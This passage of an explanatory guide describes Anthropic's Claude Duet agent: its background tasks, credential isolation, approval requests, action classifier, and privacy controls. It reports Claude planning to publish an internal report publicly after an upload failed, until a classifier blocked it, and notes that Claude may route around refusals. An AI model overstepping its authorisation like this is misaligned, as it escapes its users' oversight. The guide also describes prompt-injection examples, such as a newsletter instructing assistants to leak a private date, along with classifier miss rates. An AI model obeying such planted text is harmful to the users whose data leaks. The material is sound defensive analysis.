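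This difference also affects users' corrections. Users see the messages they didn't want and complain about them, but they rarely complain about messages they never received. If Duet adapts to these complaints, it will tend to send fewer messages over time. Its precision would rise and the user would feel that it had improved, while its recall might be falling.

Trust makes the problem worse because someone who finds the brief reliable will read less of their inbox, which was their only way of discovering what Duet left out. After the two weeks, a user could still catch some omissions by looking through one day's unflagged email each week. They could also ask a friend to send an occasional message with a realistic deadline, without saying when, and check whether Duet reports it.

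## Giving Duet a task that runs in the background

Besides choosing what to report, Duet does work the user gives it. Anthropic's examples of larger jobs include building a dashboard, a page that charts figures from several tools. Suppose the owner of three cafés wants a dashboard for October's sales. Online orders are in Shopify, catering invoices are in QuickBooks, and each café's staff enter the day's takings in a Google Drive spreadsheet.

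### From request to dashboard

The owner types or speaks a message to Duet, as they would to a colleague, and can ask for a plan before the work starts. A sensible plan would be to fetch the three sets of records, put the dates and café names into one format, add up sales by café and week, compare the total with another record, and draw the charts. The owner can read the plan in a minute and may catch a misunderstanding, such as Duet intending to cover the whole year, before it has used much of their allowance.

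Duet then collects the data. fig.blue found that Duet prefers connectors to logging in to websites. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude can now control your Mac* reports that Cowork also tries a connector first and uses the browser if there is none. The owner's three sources all have connectors, so Duet would need its browser only for something extra, such as a delivery company's website.

Duet messages the owner when the dashboard is ready. Dotson (2026) reported in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* that Duet returns finished work, such as a document or spreadsheet, for review. The owner can ask for changes in the same conversation. In Anthropic's sample conversation, a café owner complains that a slide is too busy, and Duet splits it into one slide on revenue per café and another on margin. Sending the result to someone else is a separate step that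 may need the owner's approval.

The sample also includes a useful progress report. Duet has collected 23 of 26 documents for investors and names the three that are missing. It offers to fetch two of them and explains that the third, a set of board minutes, needs the owner's sign-off. A report on the dashboard should be as specific, for instance by naming the two days in October with no takings in the spreadsheet.

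### Why the work continues with every device off

Duet runs on a cloud computer with its own browser, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic Says Claude Duet Waits for Your Approval* (2026). A cloud computer is normally a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a company's servers. The owner's phone only sends the instruction and displays the result, so the owner can turn off their phone and laptop while Duet builds the dashboard.

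Early versions of Cowork were more fragile, because the virtual machine ran on the user's computer while the model ran in Anthropic's cloud. *What Claude Cowork Actually Does and What It Doesn't* (2026) reports that a dropped connection during a task could leave the local machine running while the cloud side lost track of the work. An agent that runs entirely in the cloud doesn't depend on the user's home internet.

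A separate machine also protects the user's devices. If Duet downloads a malicious file or its code deletes a folder by mistake, the damage should stay on the virtual machine. This protection weakens if the user gives Duet access to their own computer, as fig.blue did through the desktop app for some programming work.

The separate machine doesn't protect connected accounts. If Duet changes an invoice in QuickBooks, the real invoice changes. The separate machine also doesn't make web pages safe to read, because hidden instructions work just as well on a browser in the cloud. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* warns that Cowork's built-in browser still carries a risk of prompt injection. Duet also can't add up the owner's sales records until a copy of them reaches Anthropic's servers.

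### How Duet uses an account without seeing the password

Anthropic says Duet's handling of credentials (passwords and sign-in tokens) follows the design of Claude Managed Agents, its service for hosting businesses' long-running agents. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains the design and the problem that led to it.

At first, Anthropic put every part of an agent into one container, an isolated space on a server. The code Claude wrote ran alongside the agent's access tokens, so an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read the container's contents to steal the tokens and start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic then moved the tokens out of that code's reach rather than limiting what each token allowed, because limiting them would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with a limited token.

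In the new design, the part that reasons consists of Claude and a harness, the program that calls the model and passes on its requests. The part that executes is a sandbox, where Claude's code runs. A vault outside the sandbox stores the tokens. Applied to the owner's catering invoices, one call would go like this:

1. Claude asks for a QuickBooks tool by name and supplies the dates, 1 to 31 October.
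2. The request goes to a proxy, a program that contacts outside services on Claude's behalf. It carries a token that identifies the session but can't open QuickBooks.
3. The proxy uses the session token to find the QuickBooks credential in the vault, and then calls QuickBooks.
4. QuickBooks returns the invoices, and the proxy passes them back without the credential.
5. Claude writes code to add up the invoices. The harness sends the code to the sandbox and gets the totals back.

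The harness records these events in a log that it keeps outside both itself and the sandbox.

For code repositories, the system instead uses the repository's token to copy the code when it sets up the sandbox. Claude can then fetch and submit changes without handling the token.

This design makes credentials hard to steal, but it doesn't stop Claude from misusing an account. If Claude followed a hidden instruction to delete an invoice, the proxy could attach a valid credential to that request, so other safeguards have to catch it.

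Separating the parts also limits the damage from a crash. If the sandbox fails, Claude receives an error and can request a new one. If the harness fails, a replacement reads the log and resumes from the last event. In the old design, a failed container lost the whole session. The log also keeps material that no longer fits in Claude's context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once, so Claude can reread it.

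The change also made agents faster, because a session no longer waits for a container it may not need. Anthropic reports that the median wait for the first piece of a response fell by about 60%. fig.blue found Duet faster than any other Claude app, which is consistent with this design, though Anthropic may have sped Duet up in other ways.

Anthropic has confirmed only some of these details for Duet:

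| Detail | Anthropic states it for |
|---|---|
| The agent never directly sees passwords or sign-in tokens | Duet |
| Credential handling follows the Managed Agents design | Duet |
| Work continues after the user steps away | Duet |
| A vault stores the tokens and a proxy makes the outside calls | Managed Agents |
| A replacement harness can resume from the log | Managed Agents |
| A complete log lets Anthropic's customers reconstruct a run | Managed Agents, in *The evolution of agentic surfaces* |

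The Stochastic Parrot, whose audits are written by an AI model, searched the design documents linked from Duet's announcement and found that none of them mention Duet. It conceded that citing a general design is ordinary practice. *Scaling Managed Agents* dates from April, six months before Duet's launch, so it was unlikely to name the app. The vault and proxy probably work the same way in Duet, since Anthropic uses them to keep tokens from the model. It is less certain that the log and crash recovery do, because Anthropic's statement about Duet covers only credentials.

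### Channels

Duet's channels keep a user's delegated jobs separate. fig.blue particularly liked that Duet can create and manage channels itself, because ordinary chatbots leave users to name their conversations and remember what each one contains. The keyboard shortcut Command-K opens the list of channels.

fig.blue also describes a level below the channels. A channel can start sub-threads with narrower access than its own, each working in a separate code sandbox. The café owner might have one channel for sales and another for hiring. A sub-thread of the sales channel could clean up the spreadsheet while the owner asks the main conversation about something else.

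Anthropic gives a simpler description, of a single thread that holds the user's memory, skills and apps. It may mean the top level. fig.blue's account comes from one programmer, so someone who uses Duet mainly for email may see fewer channels.

It makes sense to keep a recurring job in one channel, where Duet can easily find last month's corrections. If the owner explained in October that refunds don't count as sales, Duet should apply that rule to November's dashboard. It's still worth repeating a rule when missing it would cause a serious mistake.

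### Writing an instruction that can run unattended

The general advice in Anthropic's *What is Claude?* is to be specific and then refine the request. Refining is harder when the user is away, because Duet must either wait for an answer or guess. A good instruction answers the likely questions in advance by stating the goal, the sources, the limits and how to tell when the work is finished.

| | Weak instruction | Better instruction |
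|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Make me a sales dashboard." | "Build a one-page dashboard of October sales, by café and week, so I can see which café is falling behind." |
| Sources | None | "Use Shopify for online orders, QuickBooks for catering invoices and the 'Daily takings' sheet for sales in the cafés." |
| Limits | None | "Don't change any records or send anything. Leave out sales tax and refunds. If you can't open a source, finish the rest and tell me." |
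| Finished when | Not stated | "You've compared the total with October's bank deposits, explained any gap over 5%, and listed your assumptions." |

Even with the weak instruction, Duet might well choose the right sources from its memory of the business. But it would have to guess whether "sales" includes tax and which months to cover, and the owner might not notice a wrong guess if the page looked tidy.

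The goal helps Duet make choices that the owner didn't foresee. To show which café is falling behind, Duet might compare each one with its own September sales, since a large café will outsell a small one in any month. The instruction about unavailable sources prevents a common delay, in which an agent stops at 10 p.m. to ask a question that the owner doesn't see until morning.

The user can also say what kind of final report they want. In TechRadar's *I tried Claude Sonnet 5*, a reviewer prompted Sonnet 5, a different Claude model, to finish a job, and it listed what it had completed, what needed a person, what it had assumed and what to verify. The assumptions are the most useful part to read first, because a wrong one can affect every figure in the report.

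### How a task goes wrong

Out-of-date records can produce a convincing but misleading chart. If the bookkeeper has entered catering invoices only up to 24 October, sales will seem to collapse in the last week. Asking Duet to print the date of the newest record from each source makes this easy to spot. Missing records often appear as a zero or a total that is too low. Some services send long lists in batches, so a count of exactly 100 orders may mean Duet read only the first batch.

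A website may block Duet's browser or require a login or proof that the visitor is human. The user may then see an error message, a gap in the dashboard, or a figure that Duet took from another site instead. The user can't watch this happen because, as Dotson noted, Duet can't show its browser. It helps to tell Duet not to replace a blocked source without saying so. Once the user knows that a source is blocked, they can download the file and send it to Duet.

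Anthropic describes the preview as early and experimental, and acknowledges that Duet handles personal errands such as booking tickets less well because it is designed around work. Blocked pages are probably one reason for caution with these errands, since ticket sites often try to keep automated buyers out. Customers also usually want to see the seating plan. Duet is better suited to finding a free evening in the calendar than to buying the tickets.

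A confident but wrong figure is harder to catch, since nothing fails. Suppose the cafés took $52,000 over the counter in October, catering brought in $14,000 and online orders $18,000, for a true total of $84,000. If QuickBooks automatically imports the Shopify orders, it will show $32,000 in sales. An agent that adds the three sources together gets $102,000, because it counts the online orders twice:

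$52,000 + $32,000 + $18,000 = $102,000

The charts look normal, but the total is 21% too high. Rerunning the calculation would repeat the error. Comparing the total with bank deposits would reveal the problem, because card fees and late payments rarely explain a gap of $18,000. The owner can also check one café's figure for one week against the original records.

A large task can also reach the subscription's usage limit midway. EconoTimes' *Claude Duet’s Background Checks Draw on Subscribers’ Plan Limits* (2026) pointed out that demanding assignments need more model turns and processing, and leave less of the allowance for everything else. A dashboard may then arrive late or with some charts missing. The owner can reduce the damage by asking Duet to save its work after each source and do the most important chart first. A Pro subscriber who starts a large job on Sunday night with little allowance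 left may miss a Monday deadline.

### Why long tasks fail more often

Long tasks are risky partly because small errors accumulate. Suppose the dashboard takes 20 steps, Duet gets each one right 98% of the time, and any error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct dashboard is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If checks along the way catch and fix half the errors, each step is right 99% of the time and the chance rises to 82%. Real tasks are more forgiving in some ways because an agent can retry a failed call. But it won't retry a step that seemed to work.

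## Approving or refusing what Duet wants to do

A delegated job often ends with a step that affects someone else, such as paying a fee or emailing the finished file. Before some of these steps, Duet sends an approval request that shows what it is about to do, then waits for a yes or no.

### What needs approval

The table combines Anthropic's rules for Duet with examples of its routine work. The rules come from reports by EconoTimes and Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*, and the routine work comes from EconoTimes's article on background checks.

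| Duet does this without asking | Duet asks first | Duet won't do this, even with approval |
|---|---|---|
| Review connected accounts | Send a message | Trade securities |
| Draft email replies | Make a payment | Move money between bank accounts |
| Continue unfinished work | Sign a document | Get into someone else's account |
| Send the morning brief | Delete content | |
| | Create an account | |

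Sources differ on which messages need approval. EconoTimes listed "sending a message" among the actions that do, but Pogorelec, drawing on Anthropic's safety article three days later, wrote "potentially sensitive messages". Under the second version, a routine note to a supplier could go out without the user seeing it. The sample conversation on Anthropic's product page fits either version. Duet says it has asked the county for an inspection date, with no approval request shown, but later it asks before emailing a slide deck to an investor. The sample may leave out the approval request for the message to the county. A new user who wants to see every message could tell Duet so.

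Duet needs the user's approval each time it makes a payment or creates an account, which suggests that one approval can cover several actions of some other kinds. Background work follows the same rules, so a payment that comes up while the user is asleep has to wait until they wake up and approve it.

Duet's rules differ from those of other Claude products. Claude's Chrome extension can't make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete files, according to Anthropic, while Duet can pay, create accounts and delete with approval. Duet can't trade at all, but *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude* (Chmiel, 2026) describes a broker that lets Claude prepare orders for clients, who approve each one by hand.

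### Actions the lists don't settle

The Stochastic Parrot criticised Anthropic on launch day for promising approval on four named actions without saying where the waiting stops. Many ordinary office tasks fall in between:

| Action | Closest listed action | Why it's unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a calendar invitation | Sending a message | The organiser usually gets a reply, but a harmless one |
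| Edit a shared file | Deleting content | New text can replace a colleague's old text |
| Refund a customer | Making a payment | Money leaves the business, but through the shop's own system |
| Submit a web form | Sending a message | The form may also create an account or commit the user to something |
| Create an inbox rule | None | It affects only the user's mailbox, but can hide messages |

In the sample brief, Duet has drafted refunds and left them for the owner, which suggests that refunds need approval. Some other companies require approval for many more actions. Mistral, the French AI company, says in *Safety and approvals*, a help page for its work agent, that the agent will ask before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside service, including before it accepts an invitation. Users can more easily predict when that agent will ask, but they get many more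 requests.

A user can ask Duet whether it would check before editing a shared file, but the answer is only a prediction. Switching off the write tool is safer for anything Duet must never do without being asked. According to Anthropic, users of ordinary Claude can also set individual actions to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Duet might not follow those settings.

### The automatic check

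Duet's second safeguard is a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action. Anthropic says it is the same one that stops Claude Code from taking steps the user didn't ask for. In Claude Code's "auto mode", the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. In Duet, it works alongside the approval requests and is the main check on actions that don't trigger one.

The classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from within the company. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude planned to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this and referred the decision to the employee. Claude had a legitimate goal, but nobody had asked it to make the report public.

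The classifier and the approval request are both separate from the model that does the work, as Pogorelec explains, so nothing Duet reads on a web page can approve an action for the user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the system, and gu-log's summary of the article (2026) gives the classifier's error rates. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overstepping could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. These figures are for programming work, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

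The user and the classifier are good at catching different mistakes. Suppose the café owner asks Duet to send a customer a renewal offer, and Duet uses last year's price. The email matches the owner's request, so the classifier has little reason to block it. Only the owner knows the price went up in September. But if Duet puts the customer's contract on a public website to get around a file-size limit, the owner may never see an approval request, so the classifier has to catch it.

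### How to read a request

Pogorelec reports that each request shows the action, its destination and its content, including the recipients. In Anthropic's sample, the request to pay for the café's health permit shows the amount ($640), the purpose, the payment service, the options "Approve in Link" and "Not now", and a timer with eight minutes left.

It makes sense to check the recipient first, because sending an email to the wrong person can do more harm than wording it badly. Address books often hold two people with the same first name, or an old address for someone who has changed jobs. With a permit payment, the user can check whether the money goes to the county or to a company that files permits for a fee.

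The amount should match a source the user trusts, such as the county's fee list. A payment for the correct amount could still be a duplicate if the user's business partner has already paid the fee.

Owners should check links as carefully as attachments. In the sample, Duet's email to the investor links to the data room, an online folder of documents for investors. The folder holds 25 files by then, but the request shows only the email. Before approving, the owner should open the folder and check what the investor will be able to see, both now and if someone adds files later.

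The promises in an email matter more than its style. The email goes out under the owner's name, and sentences like "We can deliver by Friday" or "We accept the revised terms" may commit the business.

Users should consider Duet's reason for an action last. If Duet misread the original email, its explanation will repeat the mistake and may sound convincing, so users still need to check the email itself.

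In *What Your AI Approval Button Hides*, the designer Bartak (2026) recommends that a request also show the evidence, the consequence and any missing facts. Bartak argues that changing the recipient should cancel an earlier approval, and proposes testing that an outdated approval fails. Duet users can try a version of this test by changing the recipient of a harmless email after approving it but before it is sent, to see whether Duet asks again. The eight-minute timer limits the same risk, because nobody can approve a payment hours after the facts have changed, but it may also make people hurry. It is better to let a request lapse and ask Duet to prepare it again than to approve it unread.

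Duet can't tell from "Not now" what was wrong. When an action is blocked in Claude Code, Claude usually looks for another way to finish the job, and Duet might do the same after a refusal. A bare no to a payment could lead it to try another payment method, so "Don't pay this, we already have the permit" is better. Users can also give Duet instructions while it is working and follow its progress in a task list.

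### Approval by habit

All of this depends on people reading the requests, and there is good evidence that they often don't. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. By August the company put the rate at 97%.

If 99% of requests are fine, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

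Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused 6 that the classifier had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece from a software company, concludes from these results that a permission prompt is merely a queue that people learn to clear. It recommends setting limits in advance and having the system enforce them. The piece is too generous in describing Anthropic as the last company with a commercial reason to make the number look bad, because Anthropic published the number in an article arguing for fewer prompts and more automatic screening. The experiment is still informative, since its design doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as careful reading.

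Duet users may well do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and couldn't be hurt by approving the command. A shell command (a typed instruction to a computer) is also harder to judge than "$640 to the county". Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, compared with 3% of the permission prompts. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they show that people engage with a request when they understand it and care about the result.

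Pogorelec reports that Anthropic calls approval fatigue "a serious issue" for Duet too, and says it will keep adjusting how often Duet asks for approval.

### Fewer requests, clearer requests and automatic screening

Suppose Duet sends 20 requests a day and 1% of them are wrong. That makes about six wrong requests a month. A user who catches 80% of them lets through about one a month. A user who catches only 13.6%, as the testers did, lets through about five.

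Asking for approval less often should help, because people's attention fades. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even 17% is low, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

When Duet asks for approval less often, more of its actions also go unreviewed. Suppose it asks about only 5 of the 20 actions, and the user, who now has time to read the requests, catches 95% of the errors. The user then approves about one wrong action a year. But if the other 15 actions are wrong just as often, Duet will take four or five wrong actions a month without review. That is fine for drafts and private calendar entries, but not for emails to clients.

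*Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026), by the design consultancy AI Guild Blue, proposes a way to choose which actions need a person's approval. The agent would carry out reversible actions without asking, offering an undo button for minor ones and a summary to read later for important ones. A fixed rule would decide minor irreversible actions, and a person would judge only irreversible actions with high stakes. By this standard, Duet is right to ask about every payment, though a user who often makes small purchases may disagree.

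Important requests also need to look different from minor ones. In *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, a post on an AI software company's blog, Fortin (2026) cites an Anthropic study of its own staff in which one engineer compared managing agents to babysitting a child who sounds as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger. The study also found that interactive Claude sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person to answer, so frequent requests cause delays even when the user reads them carefully.

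Automatic screening could reduce the number of errors that reach the user. If the classifier stopped 89% of the wrong actions and the user then caught 80% of the rest, one wrong action would get through about every seven or eight months instead of every month. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the 89% comes from blatantly dangerous commands, and an outdated price or the wrong Elena looks harmless to a classifier.

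Anthropic is relying more on this kind of screening. On 22 October, the day after Duet's launch, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on individual and Team plans. Pogorelec's article, published four days later, still describes approval requests in Duet, so Duet may ask permission for things that ordinary Claude now does without asking.

### What the user can undo

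In its research on Claude Code, Anthropic graded harm from 0 (a fully reversible change, such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). Few of Duet's actions are at either end, because most have some effects that the user can undo and some that they can't.

| Action | What the user can usually restore | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a draft | Everything | Nothing |
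| Moving a meeting | The old time | The guests have already had a notice |
| Editing a shared file | The earlier version, if the service keeps one | Colleagues may have used the wrong figures |
| Deleting a file | The file, while it is in the recycle bin | A permanent deletion is final |
| Making a payment | The money, if the payee agrees to refund it | Possible fees, and a delay |
| Signing a contract | The earlier position, if the other side agrees to cancel | The contract may be binding until then |
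| Sending an email | Very little | The recipient has the information |

Disconnecting an account doesn't undo what Duet has already done there. If Duet has sent something wrong, the user should first pause any task that builds on it, then phone the recipient. A client who learns within ten minutes that a price was wrong will probably ignore it, but one who has spent the afternoon planning around it may expect the business to honour it.

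## Protecting private information and resisting hidden instructions

Duet is exposed to leaks because it holds private data, reads text written by strangers and can send information out.

### Why an email agent is exposed

Suppose the café owner hasn't announced the Chicago branch's opening date and wants to keep it private. A coffee wholesaler's newsletter contains an instruction for AI assistants to reply with the date of the reader's next opening. If Duet obeyed, it would reveal the date to the wholesaler. Duet could see the instruction even if the owner never opened the newsletter, because it reads new mail during its checks.

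If Duet had no access to the opening plans, it might still send a silly reply, but the reply couldn't reveal the date. If Duet read only the owner's own files, it would never see the request. This restriction is hard to arrange because calendar invitations, shared documents and web pages also contain other people's words. If Duet could write drafts but not send them, the owner would find an odd reply in the drafts folder and delete it. Duet's browser would need limits too, because it can submit forms and upload files.

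An agent can also leak information when nobody is attacking it. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests this with tasks that require agents to share some facts and withhold others. For example, when a colleague asks when someone is free, the agent should give the times without mentioning that the person has a hospital visit on Tuesday. The paper includes examples of leaks by three agents. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model than Duet's, completed two of the same tasks without leaking. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often Opus gets such tasks right.

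### The check on outgoing messages

Anthropic released Duet with a new classifier and a safety system prompt to guard against leaks. The system prompt contains Anthropic's standing instructions to Duet about what not to share, and the classifier checks each outgoing message for sensitive information. Pogorelec reports that the checks also cover files and text that Duet uploads through its browser.

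The rules depend on the kind of information:

| Information | When Duet may share it |
|---|---|
| Passwords and other credentials, full payment card and bank account numbers, government identification numbers | Never, even if the user asks |
| Health details, personal finances and other private matters | With the user's explicit consent |

Anthropic's wording indicates that the user can't override the strictest tier, though some reports of the launch left this unclear. The launch announcement says the classifier and prompt are "designed to reject requests to share the strictest tier of information". Pogorelec, summarising Anthropic's later safety article, writes that Duet must never share this information "even when asked".

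This rule will sometimes block legitimate work. Many businesses print their bank account number on invoices so that customers can pay, and an accountant may need a new employee's Social Security number. If Duet applies the rule literally, the owner will have to send these numbers personally.

An instruction to send health or financial details can count as consent to share them. "Send the October accounts to my accountant" clearly covers the accounts, but it's less clear what a looser instruction covers. In Anthropic's sample conversation, for instance, the owner asked Duet to send the investor the slide deck, and Duet added the data room link on its own.

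When the check blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit a new version for approval. The user should make sure the shorter version still answers the recipient's question.

Anthropic acknowledges that the checks may miss sensitive information or flag harmless messages during the preview. For example, they might mistake a long order number for a card number, or miss "she still can't manage the stairs," which reveals a health problem without naming one.

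### Prompt injection and the defences against it

The line in the wholesaler's newsletter is a mild case of prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that an agent reads. These instructions can be invisible to a person. The attack works because a language model receives both the user's request and the contents of an email as text, and has to work out which instructions to follow.

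Anthropic says Duet's defences come from its research on agents that use a browser. The first is training Claude to treat instructions in outside content as information rather than orders. Classifiers also screen incoming content for hidden instructions, and the classifier that checks Duet's actions adds further protection.

Before launch, red teams looked for weaknesses in Duet by behaving like attackers, and an outside firm ran a penetration test, which is an authorised attempt to break into a system. Anthropic's public bug bounty, which rewards outsiders who report security flaws, also covers Duet.

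The penetration test is weak evidence for anyone outside Anthropic because the announcement doesn't name the firm that ran it or describe what the firm found. Anthropic also presents it as a test of Duet's security infrastructure, and well-protected servers don't prevent a deceptive email from misleading the model.

Duet asks for website passwords through an encrypted form that keeps them from the model. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic warns attackers could imitate this form to trick users. A genuine request appears only within Claude during a sign-in the user has started, so a password form that arrives by email is fake.

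None of these defences is guaranteed to work. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic holds that training, system prompts and classifiers can influence what a model does, but only limits on its environment set a hard boundary. The technology site The Decoder notes that OpenAI has also said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft has developed a system called FIDES that uses information flow control. Such software tracks where data came from and blocks certain uses of it, regardless of the model's output.

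### How often attacks succeed

Duet runs on Opus 5.5. On its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its safety tests, Anthropic (2026) reports that attackers had a 1.0% chance of success against this model within 15 attempts. The test was a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan created with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. Anthropic tested the model without the extra safeguards it adds to its products, so Duet as a whole should do better.

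The Decoder reported rates of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8 in a Gray Swan test with the same number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it reports. But it warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

The rate also varies with the type of work. Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, had a rate of 4.0% when using software tools and 24.4% when operating a computer through its screen. Opus 5.5 is much more robust overall, but if it has the same weakness, Duet is safer using a connector than clicking through a website.

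Outsiders have also run tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with hidden instructions. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and every model failed at least once. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

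The competition is probably part of a series that Gray Swan has run since late 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists Anthropic among the partners that built the series with Gray Swan. Anthropic therefore probably had some part in the test, though members of the public devised the attacks.

The security company PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark is closer to Duet's office work. It hides attacks in long business tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. Opus 5 failed in 10.0% of cases (±4.2 percentage points), and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 had the same rate. PromptArmor doesn't list a result for Opus 5.5.

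| Test | Model | What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Opus 5.5 | One success within 15 attempts | 1.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Opus 5 | One success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test | Opus 5 | Any success in 129 scenarios | 0% |
| *FrontierBreach* | Opus 5 | A successful attack in a test case | 10.0% |
| Public competition | Opus 4.5 | A single successful attempt | 0.5% |

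Opus 5 appears three times, with rates from 0% to 10.0%. The rates differ because the tests use different tasks, attacks of different strength and different ways of counting them, so no single number measures how safe a model is. Each tester also has an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic wants customers to trust Claude and a security company benefits if customers worry. It would be unwise to treat 1.0% as an upper limit for Duet.

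VentureBeat reported that product safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser from 31.5% to 0.5%. Anthropic's launch announcement for Duet doesn't include comparable figures.

### Why a low rate still matters

A rate of 1.0% could still be a problem because a stranger can send the same email to thousands of people at almost no cost. If 100,000 people used Duet and each received one hostile email a month, they would receive 1.2 million a year.

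The 1.0% rate covers 15 attempts, so the average rate for one attempt must be somewhere between 0.067% (1.0% divided by 15) and 1.0%. If the emails are as effective as the attacks in the benchmark, the number that fool the model each year is between:

1,200,000 × 0.067% ≈ 800

and

1,200,000 × 1.0% = 12,000

A user who receives 12 of these emails in a year has between about a 0.8% and an 11% chance that at least one succeeds. Most users would go years without an incident, but Anthropic would have to handle hundreds or thousands of them.

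The real number should be lower, because ordinary spam is cruder than benchmark attacks and Duet's other safeguards also have to fail before an attack does any harm. If those safeguards stopped 95% of the attacks that fooled the model, between 40 and 600 would remain.

An attacker can also keep trying against one person. VentureBeat reported on a test in which Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and still 57.1% with them.

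If the attempts had all been independent and equally likely to succeed, ten would have been enough to reach 86%. The slower rise suggests that attacks almost always failed in some situations and quickly succeeded in others. A user's risk may therefore depend less on the average rate than on whether their accounts and tasks include one of the vulnerable situations.

### What Anthropic stores and uses for training

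Pogorelec reports that Duet draws on conversation history and memory until the user deletes the history or resets the memory. Disconnecting an app doesn't erase information already in memory, so a client's home address from Gmail can remain there after the user disconnects Gmail. Deleting the account removes all stored information.

Anthropic's rules on using chats for training cover all Pro and Max accounts, so they presumably apply to Duet. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic uses chats to improve its models if the user allows it or has explicitly joined a programme that involves training. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review, for example to train models for its safeguards team.

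If a user allows training on their data, Anthropic says it separates the data from their user ID, limits which employees can see it, and filters or obscures sensitive details. It also says it doesn't sell the data. These measures reduce the privacy risk but can't remove every clue to a person's identity. For example, an email about "our third café, opening in Chicago" may identify its author even if it doesn't include a name.

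The choice also affects how long Anthropic keeps data. *Does Claude train on your data?*, a third-party guide by BAA Atlas, cites Anthropic's consumer terms as saying that data is kept for five years if the user allows training and 30 days if not. The 30 days probably apply to copies that remain on Anthropic's servers after the user deletes a conversation, since Duet keeps its history until then.

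BAA Atlas also says training is on by default, while Anthropic describes it as the user's choice. Users can check the setting, which the privacy company DeleteMe says is called "Help improve Claude" and is under "Settings" and then "Privacy". DeleteMe also warns that Anthropic can use conversations on which a user submits feedback, whatever the setting. Someone who rates a morning brief could therefore share the client emails it summarises.

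Anthropic says it doesn't train on data from connected apps, but a brief mixes that data with Duet's own words, so it isn't clear whether this policy covers a summary of an email. This matters much less if the user turns off the training switch.

### Precautions and what they cost

Some precautions take almost no effort. Users can turn off "Help improve Claude", avoid giving feedback on sensitive conversations, and enter passwords only during a sign-in they started themselves. Privacy International's *Claude: Settings and good practices* also recommends removing old connections both in Claude and in the other service. Users can reconnect them later.

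The stronger precautions make Duet less useful:

| Precaution | What it protects against | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a private mailbox unconnected | Leaks of anything in it | Warnings about messages that arrive there |
| Leave the public enquiries address unconnected | Many hidden instructions from strangers | Prompt notice of new customers |
| Allow reading but not sending | Leaks through that account | Time, since the user sends every reply |
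| Ask to approve every message | Mistakes the user can recognise | Time, and attention as the requests pile up |
| Tell Duet to avoid unfamiliar websites | Hidden instructions on web pages | Research, and tasks without a connector |
| Delete history and reset memory regularly | Leaks of old information | Saved preferences and corrections |

Letting Duet read email but not send it is the best compromise for most new users. This setting blocks outgoing email even when the model has been fooled, while an instruction such as "never share my plans" may fail. Duet can still send information out through its browser or any other account with write access.

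Users with particularly sensitive mailboxes, such as therapists and lawyers, have a stronger reason to leave them unconnected. Otherwise, clients' private details would pass through Duet whenever it prepared a brief, regardless of the settings for outgoing messages. These users could instead connect a calendar that identifies clients only by initials, accepting that Duet would see when the next client is coming but not what that client has written.

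## Small-business work: invoices, payroll, hiring, contracts and purchases

Café and shop owners are better customers for Duet than therapists or lawyers because they usually have less sensitive mail and more repetitive paperwork.

### Why Anthropic wants small businesses

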